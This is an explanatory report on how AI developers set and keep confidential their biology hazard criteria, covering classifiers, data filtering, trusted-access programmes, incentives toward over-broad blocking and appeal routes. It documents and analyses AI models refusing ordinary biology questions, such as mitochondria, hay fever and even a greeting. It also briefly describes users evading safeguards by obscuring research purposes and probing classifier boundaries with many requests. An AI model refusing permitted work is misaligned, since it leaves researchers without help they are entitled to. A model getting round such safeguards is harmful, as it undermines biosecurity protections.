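# Accountability for confidential hazard criteria in AI safeguards

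## What do AI developers keep confidential about hazardous biology, and what would accountability require?

Companies that develop artificial intelligence restrict what their models will do in biology. A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, can explain a blood test or help a chemist design a medicine, but some of the same knowledge could help a person build a biological weapon. Knowledge with both beneficial and harmful uses is called dual-use. Developers write hazard criteria, which are the rules, lists, examples and thresholds they use to judge whether content or a request is too dangerous to allow. A safeguard is any measure that keeps a model from giving dangerous help.

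Developers publish only part of their hazard criteria because an exact account of the limits could help someone who means harm. As a result, the developer that writes and applies the rules is often the only party that can read them in full. Governments have faced the same problem with classified documents, export controls and surveillance courts, as has Meta, the owner of Facebook, with a secret list of dangerous organisations. In AI, the pace of change is a further problem. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, loosened the biology restrictions on its most capable public models twice in the five months after it first released one.

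### Where the criteria act

Developers apply hazard criteria when they choose training data, train a model to refuse, check requests with a separate system, and decide who may use a less restricted version.

The earliest safeguard is to filter hazardous material out of a model's training data. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke et al., 2026) describes two cases, both from specialised biology models. The developers of ESM3, which generates proteins, excluded viral proteins, and the model did noticeably worse on tests about viruses. The developers of Evo 2, which learns from genomes, excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus, including humans), and the model predicted poorly how mutations affect human viruses. Further training can undo such a filter. When some of the same researchers who wrote the paper trained Evo 2 on the missing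 human viruses, it became better at predicting viral sequences held back from that training and variants of the COVID-19 virus that escape immunity.

These developers had no common standard to follow. Jassi Pannu of Johns Hopkins University, one of the paper's authors, told the news site Axios that no expert-backed guidance exists on which data pose meaningful risks, so some developers "make their best guess" (*AI's big biosecurity blind spot*). Bloomfield and colleagues propose a standard with five Biosecurity Data Levels, which sort data by what an AI system could learn from them.

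- BDL-0 holds the vast majority of biological data and carries no restriction.
- BDL-1 covers the general make-up of viruses that infect eukaryotes.
- BDL-2 covers traits such as the ability to cross between species or escape diagnostic tests, in virus families that could cause pandemics in animals.
- BDL-3 covers transmissibility, virulence, immune evasion and resistance to medical countermeasures in viruses likely to infect humans.
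- BDL-4 covers variants in which those first three traits exceed anything in the known natural strains, in families likely to cause human pandemics.

The restrictions tighten with each level. The paper describes the scheme as preliminary. It is based on the assumption that functional data, which link a genetic sequence to what the virus does, matter most for dangerous capabilities. That assumption may be wrong, because some existing models predict viral fitness from sequences alone. If that ability generalises, the levels need revision. The paper also proposes lifting the restrictions on a pathogen that is causing a significant outbreak, when fast sharing does the most good.

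The developer next trains the finished model to refuse certain requests. The criteria then exist only in the model's learned behaviour, which a jailbreak (a prompt written to get round the training) can sometimes defeat. Developers therefore add classifiers, smaller automated systems that check requests and answers and block or reroute those they flag as hazardous. Anthropic makes the training data for its classifiers from a set of written rules, the classifier constitution. Finally, developers apply criteria to people through trusted access, which gives vetted users a model with fewer restrictions. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, runs such a programme for selected institutions. Its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* acknowledges that the standard safeguards "can create high friction for some researchers".

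Users can see some of these measures at work but not others. When a classifier blocks a biology request to Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic put on general release in June 2026, the request falls back to a less capable model. According to Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*, the user sees a notice of the switch and a label on the answer. The notice has limits, because the classifiers also check files, search results and stored memory, so text the user never typed can cause the block. But the user knows that something happened and can complain. A user of a model with filtered training data sees only a weak answer, which looks the same whether the developer removed the relevant material or the model never learned it well. That user also couldn't appeal in the ordinary way, because an appeal contests a decision about a particular request, and the developer filtered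 the data before any request existed. Reversing the filter means retraining the model, so outsiders have to scrutinize the filtering criteria themselves, preferably before training starts.

Some measures, such as degrading a model's answers, fall between a visible block and an invisible gap. At launch, Fable 5 gave degraded answers to prompts about building cutting-edge AI, according to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Anthropic's help page now lists a narrow set of those tasks among the requests that cause a visible switch.

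### The boundary around biology in Claude Fable 5

Anthropic's biology criteria were once narrow. Its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the stricter protections the company introduced with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, said at the time that some bioweapons might kill people without causing a pandemic and that the company was not trying to block every such misuse. The aim, he said in TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, was to "really narrowly target the most pernicious".

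In its launch announcement for Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, Anthropic wrote that it was no longer certain that a narrow selection was enough, because it worried about well-resourced malicious actors and because models had become better at real scientific tasks. As evidence, it described a test on the viral shells that carry gene therapies into cells. The models had to predict how a genetic change would affect the assembly of the shell, using unpublished candidates from the company Dyno Therapeutics. Anthropic's newest models beat specialised protein models without specific training for the task. A skill that helps to design a therapy could also help to design a dangerous virus, so Fable 5 passed most requests about biology and chemistry to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

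The initial safeguards were this broad because of the release schedule as well as the hazard. Anthropic says in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that it deliberately launched with almost all biology queries blocked, knowing that many harmless requests would fail, because the alternative was to hold the model back for weeks or months. The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’* reports that users complained about benign requests setting off the safeguards, with some sessions stopping in the middle of a task.

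Over several weeks that summer, Anthropic rewrote the classifier constitution to set out in detail which benign uses are allowed, and asked experts inside and outside the company to comment. It then produced new training data from the revised rules, retrained the classifier and checked that it still caught harmful content and dual-use research. On 7 August the company announced about 85% fewer biology fallbacks in its own tests. That figure counts blocks and does not show how many of the remaining ones are mistakes. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, from September, applies the 85% more narrowly, to benign requests about elementary biology and medical questions.

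Questions about symptoms, laboratory results and school biology now mostly pass. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still fall back to another model, now the newer Claude Opus 5. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a blood pressure drug that scientists developed from components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. A classifier has trouble distinguishing such work from an attempt to make a poison from the request alone. Anthropic also keeps a deliberate safety margin of requests that are very likely benign but that the classifier blocks anyway. The August update shrank this margin but did not remove it. When the classifier blocks a harmless request in the margin, the false positive is intentional, but the researcher who made the request cannot tell it from an ordinary classifier error.

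Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that biology blocks fell by about another 40% with Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, but that the classifiers still block most biology research tasks. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before.

### The layers of a hazard criterion

A developer's hazard criteria have several layers, and it can publish one and withhold another. The outermost layer is the public list of categories. For Fable 5, the help page lists only virology, toxicology, drug design and molecular design. This is less detail than Anthropic gives for cybersecurity on its Opus and Sonnet models, where it publishes two categories with examples of each. "Prohibited use" covers activities with almost no legitimate purpose, such as writing ransomware, while "high-risk dual use" covers activities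 that defenders also need to do, such as exploiting software vulnerabilities.

Within each category, detailed rules settle the cases that the topic name leaves open. For example, a nursing student's question about how a virus spreads through a hospital ward is educational, clinical and virological, and the constitution presumably settles which description counts. Anthropic's August announcement describes the constitution and names some kinds of request that should now pass, but it does not include the rules. The Biosecurity Data Levels also lack detailed rules, but in their case nobody has written them yet. Bloomfield and colleagues ask scientists and policymakers to turn their broad categories into technical documents that people can apply consistently.

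The third layer is the examples and test sets, the sample requests the developer uses to train and evaluate a classifier. These are the most sensitive part, because a good collection of hazardous requests is itself a guide to hazardous work. They also determine how the rules work in practice. If the examples are badly chosen, the classifier will block the wrong things even when the rule is clear, and someone who read only the rule would miss the fault.

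The last kind of confidential criterion is the numerical threshold. A classifier needs one for blocking content, and a developer needs another for deciding when a model is dangerous enough to require stricter safeguards. Companies often publish measurements without saying what result would have changed their decision. For Mythos 5.2, the less restricted twin of Fable 5.2, Anthropic reported that experts would have needed an estimated 15 working days to reproduce certain biology work without the model, up from 8.4 days for Opus 5.5. The company judged that the model had not reached its next biology threshold. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Zvi Mowshowitz agrees but objects that readers cannot tell what higher number would have reversed that judgement.

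Of the four layers, the public can usually read the category and some test results, but companies mostly keep the detailed rules, examples and cut-offs confidential.

### The case for confidentiality and the case against

Someone who knew the exact rules could word a dangerous task to stay just inside them. Anthropic argues that sophisticated actors already present dangerous work as ordinary research, and in September 2026 it published five case studies of users who had done something similar. In the CNN report *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*, McPhillips describes users who got round regional controls and obscured the purpose of their research, some of it possibly gain-of-function work, which gives a pathogen new or stronger abilities. Anthropic is the only source for these cases. They also show people hiding their purpose without a published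 rulebook, so they are better evidence of a motive to evade the rules than of the harm that publishing them would do. Even if the rules stay secret, an attacker can send many requests and note which ones fall back. Anthropic evidently expects this, since it charges for biology requests that it blocks before any answer begins, to disrupt coordinated attacks on the safeguards. Confidentiality still has some value when the harm could be catastrophic, because it makes finding the boundary slower and more expensive.

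But confidentiality also protects the developer's mistakes. Outsiders cannot tell whether the August update corrected needless caution or accepted more risk, because either would result in fewer blocks. Blocking too much makes a model less useful than its rivals and blocking too little risks a disaster, but neither pressure guarantees that the developer draws the line where the science would put it. The Biosecurity Data Levels are a modest counterexample to the claim that everything must be secret, since a public paper names the worrying traits and types of data they cover. The physician Céline Gounder (2026) points out in *Anthropic report* that no law requires Anthropic to block users and that it blocked the five users voluntarily. The company could therefore also choose to stop.

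### Six tests for oversight

Both arguments can be right about different layers. An external reviewer could also address the secrecy by checking the rules without publishing them. Such a reviewer is a person or body outside the developer that sees non-public material and reports on it. Whether this amounts to accountability depends on the terms of the review, which six tests examine.

- Access: can the reviewer read the actual rules, examples and thresholds, or only a summary that the developer wrote?
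- Competence: does the reviewer understand both the biology and the way the safeguard works?
- Independence: can the reviewer reach an unwelcome finding without losing money, position or future access?
- Power to change the outcome: does anyone have to act on what the reviewer finds?
- Speed: does the answer arrive while the model and its criteria are still in use?
- Public reporting: can people who will never see the criteria learn what the reviewer concluded?

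The consultation on Fable 5's constitution is a useful first case. It passes the test of speed, since the whole rewrite took several weeks, and the people consulted may well have been competent. But Anthropic's announcement does not name the outside experts or report what they advised, so on that evidence the consultation fails the test of public reporting. The announcement also leaves open whether the experts read the full text and whether the company had to answer their objections. From this account, an outsider cannot assess the consultation's access, independence or power.

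## Why do confidential hazard lists tend to become too broad?

Anthropic describes the safety margin around its biology rules as deliberate caution. A hazard list can also grow too broad because its writers face more blame for allowing too much than for blocking too much. If a model helps someone start an epidemic, investigators will ask which company let the request through, who wrote the rule and who approved it. If a model refuses a harmless question and a treatment arrives a year late as a result, neither the patients who suffered nor anyone else will know that the refusal harmed them. An employee or official who wants to avoid blame will therefore block too much. Critics of government secrecy and of drug regulation have made this argument for decades. Confidentiality makes needless entries harder to catch, because the people best placed to spot them cannot read the list.

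### The threshold for blocking

The argument has a simple mathematical form. Let p be the probability that a request leads to harm if the model answers it. Let M be the loss from missing a harmful request and B the loss from blocking a harmless one. Answering carries an expected loss of p × M. Blocking carries an expected loss of (1 − p) × B, since a block costs something only when the request was harmless. Blocking is the better choice when p × M is larger than (1 − p) × B, which happens when p is above

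p* = B / (B + M).

If B is 1 and M is 1,000 (invented numbers), p* is about 0.1%, so someone who counts both losses in full will block any request with more than about a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing harm. If the decision-maker instead feels all of M but only 1% of B, because strangers bear the rest, the threshold falls to about 1 in 100,000. This decision-maker blocks every request between the two thresholds, even though society would be better off if the model answered them. The bias depends on the difference between the two shares, so someone who felt only 1% of both losses would choose the same threshold as someone who felt both in full.

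Exaggerating M has the same effect as ignoring part of B. In *Regulating Ambiguous Risks*, Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2014) model a drug regulator who gives extra weight to deaths caused by a drug. A regulator who counts each of these deaths as 1.5 deaths would only just accept a drug that saves 15% of patients and kills 10%, even though more patients survive with it. They also warn that cautious assumptions multiply. The US Environmental Protection Agency has sometimes multiplied near-worst-case values for several quantities, which gave a risk estimate beyond the 99th percentile of the actual distribution. A hazard list could grow in the same way if the people who draft a rule, label the examples and set the cut-off each add a margin without allowing for the others.

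### Officials who classify documents

Goitein and Shapiro (2011) give the fullest account of these incentives in government secrecy in *Reducing Overclassification Through Accountability*, a report for the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University. They quote a 1956 Defense Department committee, which found that superiors might severely criticise a subordinate for releasing sensitive information but rarely for protecting too much. A former FBI official called it a truism that "no one ever got in trouble for over-classifying". The rules allowed officials who classified information improperly to be stripped of their authority to classify or fired, but Goitein and Shapiro found no sign that this had ever happened.

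Classifying was also less work than leaving a document open. Some government computer systems offered a default classification level in a drop-down menu, and officials did not have to write down what damage disclosure would do. Deciding that a document was safe to release took a careful review, and busy officials had little time for one.

People with access to classified documents could challenge their classification, but they had little reason to. In the 2010 fiscal year they brought 722 formal challenges, while officials made nearly 77 million classification decisions. Even if only a tenth of those decisions were wrong, there was about one challenge for every 10,000 mistakes. Challengers got no reward, risked their colleagues' resentment and sometimes had to bring the challenge to the same official who had made the decision.

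Most of this evidence is testimony from officials and commissions. It shows that people inside the system recognised the incentive, but it does not isolate the effect of blame, as a comparison of agencies with different penalties might. Goitein and Shapiro describe other motives, including rivalry between agencies, embarrassment and the wish to avoid debate. One former national security official estimated that protecting bureaucratic turf accounted for as much as 90% of classification. If he was even roughly right, fear of blame explains only a small part of the excess. Their report recommends that officials write a short explanation of each classification decision. The Federation of American Scientists' *Reducing Overclassification Through Accountability* (2011), a commentary on the report, welcomed a trial of the idea but doubted that it would work as intended.

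### Drug regulators

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether a medicine may go on sale, faces a similar choice. It can approve a drug that turns out to be harmful or withhold one that would have saved lives. Alexander Schmidt, a former head of the agency, said that he could not find one case in its history of a congressional committee investigating a failure to approve a drug, and that hearings criticising approvals were too frequent to count. Pandolfi quotes him in *The Invisible Graveyard* and suggests that a three-year delay in approving beta blockers, a class of heart drugs, may have cost about 30,000 American lives.

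One of the two mistakes is also easier to notice. *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay* points out that a bad drug on the market causes injuries, complaints and lawsuits, which lead to a correction, while a good drug that never reaches the market produces no such signal. The manufacturer knows about the delay, but according to the Cato Institute (2016), a libertarian think tank, companies hesitate to antagonise the FDA or alarm investors by complaining too loudly.

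Viscusi and Zeckhauser offer more direct evidence of what decision-makers were thinking. In the early 1980s they trained FDA officials in decision analysis and asked why the officials did not want to rely on estimates of uncertain risks. The most common answer was that they did not want to be responsible for the next thalidomide, a morning-sickness drug that caused severe birth defects in Europe. Yet the FDA had been right in that case, since it had never approved thalidomide for morning sickness.

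In a separate experiment, Viscusi asked 91 state court judges to imagine that they ran a drug company and had to choose between two products used in medical scans. The old product killed one patient in 100,000. The best estimate for the new product was one in 150,000, but scientists' estimates ranged from zero to one in 50,000. Although the new product had the lower expected risk, 57% of the judges chose the old one, and most of those who did said that a known risk carried less danger of legal liability. The judges were only playing a role, but the result is relevant to AI because the risk of answering a biology question is nearly always uncertain in this way.

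The case against the FDA has weaknesses. Many of the agency's critics favour less regulation in general. Viscusi and Zeckhauser acknowledge that outsiders cannot easily observe how it balances safety against benefit, and they analyse a simplified version of its policy. The agency has also become faster. AIDS activists held a protest called "Seize Control of the FDA" in October 1988, and two weeks later the agency announced a quicker process for HIV drugs. After a 1992 law set target times for reviews, the median time to approve a standard drug fell from 22 months in 1993 to about 12 in 2003.

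Fear of criticism can also push a regulator to approve too much. In Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008), the political scientist Daniel Carpenter says that investors, analysts and patient groups press the FDA as a deadline approaches. He says that doubling the penalty for missing a deadline could quadruple the size of the resulting error. The Genetic Literacy Project describes the FDA's approval of Aduhelm, an Alzheimer's drug, despite serious doubts about whether it worked. Two committees of the House of Representatives later investigated. Officials seem to respond to harm when its victims are organised and visible, as patients waiting for a drug sometimes are.

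### Wide margins without any bias

A broad list does not prove self-protection, because a very large M justifies a very low threshold. Suppose that, in the earlier example, the harm from a missed request were 100,000 rather than 1,000, and the decision-maker counted B in full. The threshold would be about 0.001%, the same as for the biased decision-maker. An outsider who saw only which requests the model refused could not tell which of the two decision-makers had set the threshold. The larger number is not absurd for biology, since a pandemic could kill millions of people and nobody could undo it.

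However, M should count only the harm that the blocked answer would add. If an attacker can get the same answer from a textbook or another model, blocking it prevents little harm. B also depends on the alternatives. When a Claude Fable 5 user's request falls back to a weaker model, the user loses the difference in quality between the two answers, which may be small for a school question and large for a problem in drug design.

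An inaccurate classifier is another possible cause of breadth. If it cannot distinguish a question about vaccines from a question about weapons, it must block both to catch the second. Better training can then reduce false positives without changing how the developer values the two losses. Anthropic describes its August update partly as an improvement of this kind, saying that the classifier had become better at distinguishing benign requests from dual-use ones.

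### The pressure from customers

Unlike a government agency, a developer loses money when it turns people away. NDTV Profit's *Claude Fable 5 AI Model Refuses To Explain Caterpillar Metamorphosis Into Butterfly* (2026) reports that some users threatened to cancel their subscriptions in July. Blocks can also complicate independent tests. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* explains that in some evaluations the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered the flagged questions instead of Fable 5, so testers had to search the logs to see which model they were scoring. A company that wants its best model to look good has a reason to reduce these switches.

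This pressure is real, but it is a poor substitute for counting B in full. It comes from customers, who can cancel, and leaves out the future patients who might benefit from a blocked researcher's work. It is also likely to be strongest on topics with many users, so it does more for everyday medical questions than for virology. Anthropic's August update did unblock the everyday questions and leave professional research blocked, but a developer concerned only with safety might have done the same, because specialist questions are also more dangerous.

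Commercial pressure can even make a list broader. Blocking almost all biology let Anthropic launch Fable 5 sooner. For a company with customers in many fields, shutting out one field for two months may cost less than delaying the launch for everyone.

### The dispute over biology limits in 2026

Complaints about Fable 5 began within days of its release in June. Spider's Web's *Najpotężniejsze AI na świecie nie chce mówić o katarze* (2026), a Polish article on a test by The Verge, lists questions that the model would not answer, including what mitochondria are, how mRNA vaccines work and what causes hay fever. The model did explain TNT, the use of chlorine as a chemical weapon and the basics of nuclear fission, but refused to discuss the nerve agent sarin. The contrast suggests that Anthropic considered biology more dangerous, since a company that only feared bad headlines would have had reason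 to block the chlorine question too. An Anthropic spokeswoman acknowledged to The Verge that the biology safeguards were overly conservative.

Researchers also complained. Mike Famulare, a scientist at the Gates Foundation's Institute for Disease Modeling, reported that the classifier switched models at the start of nearly every session on his account, even when he typed only "Hello". *It blocked us at 'hello'*, which carried his report, noted that Anthropic did not immediately answer a request to quantify its refusals. No sensible safety margin would include a greeting, so this looks like a malfunction, perhaps set off by other material in the session.

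An anonymous biologist raises a more fundamental objection in Cremieux's *Anthropic, please don’t ruin bio for everyone*, a guest post in a newsletter. The biologist argues that all technology is dual-use and that anyone who wants to restrict a technology must show that it is unusually harmful. The biologist also argues that a more intelligent model should not produce a sudden jump in danger, because progress in biology depends on slow physical experiments. If that is right, M is smaller than Anthropic believes.

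The biologist also complains that outsiders cannot inspect the tests behind the restrictions, and so examined a biology benchmark that Anthropic had made available. One question required naming the human organ a dataset came from, but the genes were from a mouse. The biologist admits to checking only some of the questions and possibly making mistakes. Errors in a general biology test are a reason to let someone outside the company check the confidential risk tests, though they do not show that those tests are wrong.

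Anthropic responds that its assessments found Fable 5 could give a malicious user significant help that was not available elsewhere. It also cites the US intelligence agencies' 2026 threat assessment, according to which several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes. These are reasons to believe that M is large, but they do not establish where the boundary should lie. The August announcement also gives no figure for the harmful requests that the retrained classifier misses.

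The dispute continued after the update. *Asking open models about molecular biology* (bede.im, September 2026) describes how the researchers Bede Constantinides and Joshua Quick asked several models about a method of removing human DNA from patient samples to make microbial DNA easier to study. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. Claude Opus 5 answered, as did four open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Quick, a molecular biologist who both wrote the question and graded the answers, gave the best open-weight answers 85% and the Opus 5 answer 75%. The test consisted of only this question. Constantinides and Quick also recall that an earlier version of Opus refused a question about the structure of DNA in the same week that it freely discussed the genomes of dangerous viruses. A deliberately broad safety margin should block the discussion of viruses first, so this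 pattern suggests an unreliable classifier more than caution or self-protection.

### Telling caution from self-protection

A developer could justify its margin by recording its estimates of B and M before it sets the threshold. FEE, a free-market advocacy group, describes a study that did something similar for drugs. The researchers estimated the harm of rejecting a good drug from data on deaths and disability, and the harm of approving a bad one from data on harm from medical treatment. They then calculated how strict the approval standard should be and found that the FDA's standard was often far too conservative. Estimates for an engineered pandemic would be much less certain, so the calculation would give a wide range of thresholds, but a margin far outside that range would still need another explanation.

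Biologists could estimate the missing probabilities from the developer's own records by examining a sample of requests from just inside the boundary and judging how likely each one was to contribute to harm. They could also compare the margins around a notorious pathogen and an obscure one that is equally dangerous. A wider margin around the notorious pathogen would suggest fear of blame, since justified caution should produce similar margins for both.

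It would also help to know how a developer reacts when a rival's model starts answering the same questions. Its own refusal then prevents less harm, so a developer weighing real losses should reconsider the rule, while one protecting itself has no reason to, because nobody will blame it for a rival's answer.

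## What can a legitimate researcher do after being blocked?

A researcher whose harmless request falls inside a developer's safety margin needs a way to show that the work is legitimate. Companies that make DNA to order have handled such cases longer than AI developers have. A laboratory sends a genetic sequence as text and receives the physical molecule, so the company has to judge both the sequence and the customer.

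### How a DNA company handles a flagged order

Many of the larger DNA manufacturers belong to the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group founded in 2009, and follow its shared screening protocol. Software compares each ordered sequence with known sequences from dangerous pathogens and toxins. If there is a match, a trained employee checks what the matching stretch does, because dangerous organisms share many ordinary genes with harmless relatives. If the employee is still concerned, the company asks the customer what the DNA is for, where the work will take place and who oversees it. The company then fills or declines the order. The US government also advises companies to contact the FBI about suspicious orders.

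In 2024 the White House science office issued a framework under which researchers with federal funding would have to buy from companies that screen orders and customers. A May 2025 executive order directed the office to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, but the office missed that deadline. The 2024 framework did not give refused customers a right of appeal.

Even so, the customer gets a chance to explain. A chemist who ordered a gene for a snake venom protein could tell the company it was for developing a blood pressure drug, whereas an AI classifier can use only what is in the conversation. This is partly because DNA takes days to make and ship, which gives an employee time to read an email, while a chatbot answers in seconds and a single research session can contain hundreds of requests. AI developers therefore vet the user in advance and then relax the restrictions for everything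 that user does.

A customer whose DNA order is refused can also try another manufacturer. This helps an honest researcher turned away by an overcautious employee, but it helps a dangerous customer just as much.

### Access that a third party controls

In a study published in *Science* in 2025, a team from Microsoft and other organisations tested how well DNA screening software handles sequences from AI design tools. The team judged some of its data and tools to be dual-use because they could help someone get past the screening. Microsoft then worked with the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit, to sort the material into tiers with different conditions of access. A researcher who wants the restricted files applies to IBBIS, biosecurity experts review the request, and an approved applicant signs an agreement suited to the tier. Carter and Butchello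 (2026) cite this arrangement as a model for the field in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*.

Microsoft thus gave up control over who may see its own hazardous material. IBBIS sells no AI model and has less reason than Microsoft to worry about how approving or refusing a request affects Microsoft's business. However, its workload is small because it manages the files from one specialised study, while an AI developer may have thousands of biologists among its customers.

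Carter and Butchello's report for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit, sets out a broader scheme for AI tools trained on biological data, with four levels of risk. Developers would release level 1 tools openly and ask users of the other three levels to show that they are legitimate, with stricter checks at each level. The checks would also depend on how much of the tool a user receives. Someone who downloads a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, can remove its safeguards and pass it on, and the developer cannot take it back. A user who only sends requests to a model on the developer's computers can do neither, so the developer can apply looser checks. Google DeepMind already does this with AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structure of proteins. Anyone may use a version of it online, but only users with an academic or other non-commercial affiliation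 may download the weights.

Carter and Butchello give equal weight to security and fair access. They ask the platforms that host such tools to use "transparent, defensible, and consistently applied criteria" and to let researchers in unusual circumstances qualify. They based the scheme on interviews and a workshop with developers, funders and biosecurity experts, so it reflects informed opinion more than any record of success. The scheme covers specialised tools, and a general chatbot can help with far more stages of a project than a protein model can, which may justify stricter checks. But Claude and ChatGPT run on their developers' computers, which under the NTI scheme is a reason to give more people access.

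### OpenAI's programmes

OpenAI offers several routes. The broadest, Trusted Access for Biology Research, relaxes the restrictions on OpenAI's ordinary models. *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, the programme's application form and contract, limits membership to organisations. The applicant must prove their identity, affiliation and authority to apply on the organisation's behalf, and describe research that fits the institution's mission. OpenAI may ask for more documents before approval and at any time afterwards. The permitted uses are wide and include vaccine development, diagnostics, public health, teaching under institutional supervision and the assessment of life-science investments.

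The customer must also declare which of several controls it has in place for its own staff, including channels for reporting misconduct, measures against insiders abusing their access, and a named person who monitors use of the programme. It must report suspected misuse or unauthorised access within 24 hours. A pharmaceutical company probably has a department to handle this, which a laboratory with a professor and three students probably lacks.

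OpenAI accepts few duties in return. It may take "any action it deems necessary, in its sole discretion" to protect its services or its business, including suspending or ending access without a refund. The contract sets no deadline for deciding applications, does not require OpenAI to give reasons and provides no internal or external appeal. Companies often reserve such broad rights in contracts for online services, and OpenAI needs to be able to cut off a dangerous user quickly. But the clause covers threats to the company's business as well as to public safety, and it does not require OpenAI to review an emergency suspension once the emergency is over.

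The more specialised route is access to GPT-Rosalind, a family of models for life-science research. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* describes two levels of access. Rosalind Discovery covers everyday work such as reading literature, analysing data and planning experiments. Rosalind Research covers frontier work, has different safeguards and includes the newest model, GPT-6 Rosalind Research. An organisation with Discovery access needs a further review to get Research access. Organisations apply under a business contract, while laboratories at American universities apply through the head of the laboratory under a separate academic plan. Approval covers only that laboratory, not the rest of the university.

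OpenAI's *Request access*, an earlier form for the GPT-Rosalind preview, describes the criteria more fully. OpenAI looked for research with a clear public benefit, strong governance and secure computer systems, and it checked the applicant's government ID. It told applicants that a team member would review each submission and that rejected applicants might be eligible later.

Institutional applicants to GPT-Rosalind can now follow the status of their request online. OpenAI tells anyone who wants to question a decision to follow the instructions in the decision notice, or to contact support if those are unclear. On its help page, OpenAI gives no typical waiting time and does not say whether the notice explains the decision. It also warns that a new application does not guarantee approval. If the notice gives no reason, a refused laboratory could spend weeks correcting the wrong part of its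 application.

Customers with a service agreement have a third option, the Life Science Research Special Access Program. OpenAI tells them to request an application from their account representative, which excludes researchers without a representative. Approved users still face blocks on answers associated with weapons or other acute risks.

### Anthropic's programme

Anthropic's equivalent is the Life Sciences Verification Program, which gives approved users a Mythos model with fewer biology restrictions than the public Fable version. In late August 2026, Anthropic said it was setting up an access programme with the US government and had enrolled the first participants. The programme was an invitation-only trial at the start of September, according to *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026), an article by IntuitionLabs, which advises life-science companies. By November, when Anthropic released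 Mythos 5.2, researchers could apply.

Anthropic publishes less about its conditions than OpenAI does. Its product page, *Claude Mythos 5.2*, says that access goes to vetted organisations and that Anthropic keeps users' data for 30 days by default to monitor safety. The page does not list the criteria or say how long a review takes, whether a refused applicant learns why, or who would hear an appeal. Of the 18 articles in the *Safeguards* collection in Anthropic's help centre, two concern the parallel cybersecurity programme and its security requirements, but none mentions the life-science programme in its title.

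Anthropic had already verified some scientists for another purpose. In the same August announcement, it offered research groups 10,000 free or discounted subscriptions, which the head of a group at an academic or non-profit institution could claim after a check. It said biologists and chemists would remain limited to its less capable Opus models for the time being. The two decisions are compatible, because confirming that someone runs a laboratory takes much less work than judging whether the laboratory can keep a powerful model secure. But the offer shows that Anthropic can check scientists' credentials on a large scale, and it could reuse those checks as the first step of a trusted access review.

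Anthropic is also becoming a biology company. The Korea Times' *Anthropic quietly sets up biology lab as it ramps AI drug program* (2026) reports that Anthropic has built a laboratory in the San Francisco Bay Area and bought Coefficient Bio for about $400 million in stock. Anthropic says the laboratory is not specifically for drug discovery and that it is concentrating on diseases the pharmaceutical industry neglects. Even if that remains true, some firms that apply to use Mythos may come to see Anthropic as a competitor. Nobody has shown that commercial interests have influenced an access decision, but an applicant who suspected this would have to complain to Anthropic itself.

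### Researchers without an institutional account

These programmes suit researchers whose employers have a contract with the developer, but many scientists pay for their own subscriptions. In *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, a discussion on OpenAI's community forum, a virologist in Taiwan writes that the classifier blocked a question about changes in acidity inside virus-infected cells. The virologist's university has no institutional account or budget for one, and the automated help service kept repeating the advice to apply for trusted access. GPT-Rosalind's academic plan would not help either, because it is for laboratories at American universities.

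Others in the discussion have similar problems. A doctoral student in the United States with five years of immunology research uses a personal account that the department pays for, and says the restrictions affect half their work. A user who wanted help proofreading a finished manuscript tried to register but could not do so as an individual. The first poster fears that the rules will widen the gap between large research centres and laboratories in countries such as Brazil, where equipment and computing are already harder to obtain.

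OpenAI has not confirmed these accounts, and people who received access without trouble had little reason to join the discussion, so the posts cannot show how common the problem is. But the central complaint is consistent with OpenAI's terms, which make no provision for individuals. Most of these researchers appear to have an affiliation that OpenAI could check. They lack an employer willing to sign a contract, but that is weak evidence of whether their work is dangerous. The doctoral student proposes an annual review of individuals, based on a background check, academic records, publications and a questionnaire.

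OpenAI has made one exception for smaller groups. The Decoder's *OpenAI is giving away its life sciences AI model* describes the Rosalind Biodefense programme, through which small and medium-sized teams, academics and non-profits can apply for free access to GPT-Rosalind. SecureDNA, which screens DNA orders, is among the early users. The programme is for work on pandemic defence, so a small group studying diabetes or plant genetics would not qualify.

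Another proposal would make institutions responsible for the checks. *Know Your Scientist* (Feldman, Feldman and Anton, 2026) borrows from the "know your customer" rules that require banks to verify their clients' identities. It argues that no software can yet reliably predict whether a new protein is dangerous, so the company hosting a biological AI tool should rely more on knowing who is using it. Researchers would apply through a university, hospital or company, which would confirm their identity and purpose. The host would keep a list of trusted institutions and require more of them for riskier models. It would also screen the model's outputs and watch for use that does not fit the declared research.

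Under this scheme, a flagged result leads to a conversation, as it does at a DNA company. Feldman and colleagues give the example of a researcher who designs sequences that resemble influenza proteins. The system flags and may freeze them, but a human reviewer sees that the researcher is developing an influenza vaccine and lets the work continue. If the researcher had registered to study mitochondria, the reviewer would investigate further. Feldman and colleagues also say that a person should review the case before the host suspends or revokes anyone's access.

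The scheme lets institutions sponsor visiting scholars and independent researchers. This would help some of the people on the forum, but a sponsor must be willing to risk its own standing, since a guest's misuse would count against the sponsor. Feldman and colleagues suggest that a refusal to sponsor someone should count as a sign of risk. That seems unfair to researchers with few connections, because a busy university may refuse to avoid the paperwork. It would also give university administrators the same incentive to refuse too often that the officials in the previous section have.

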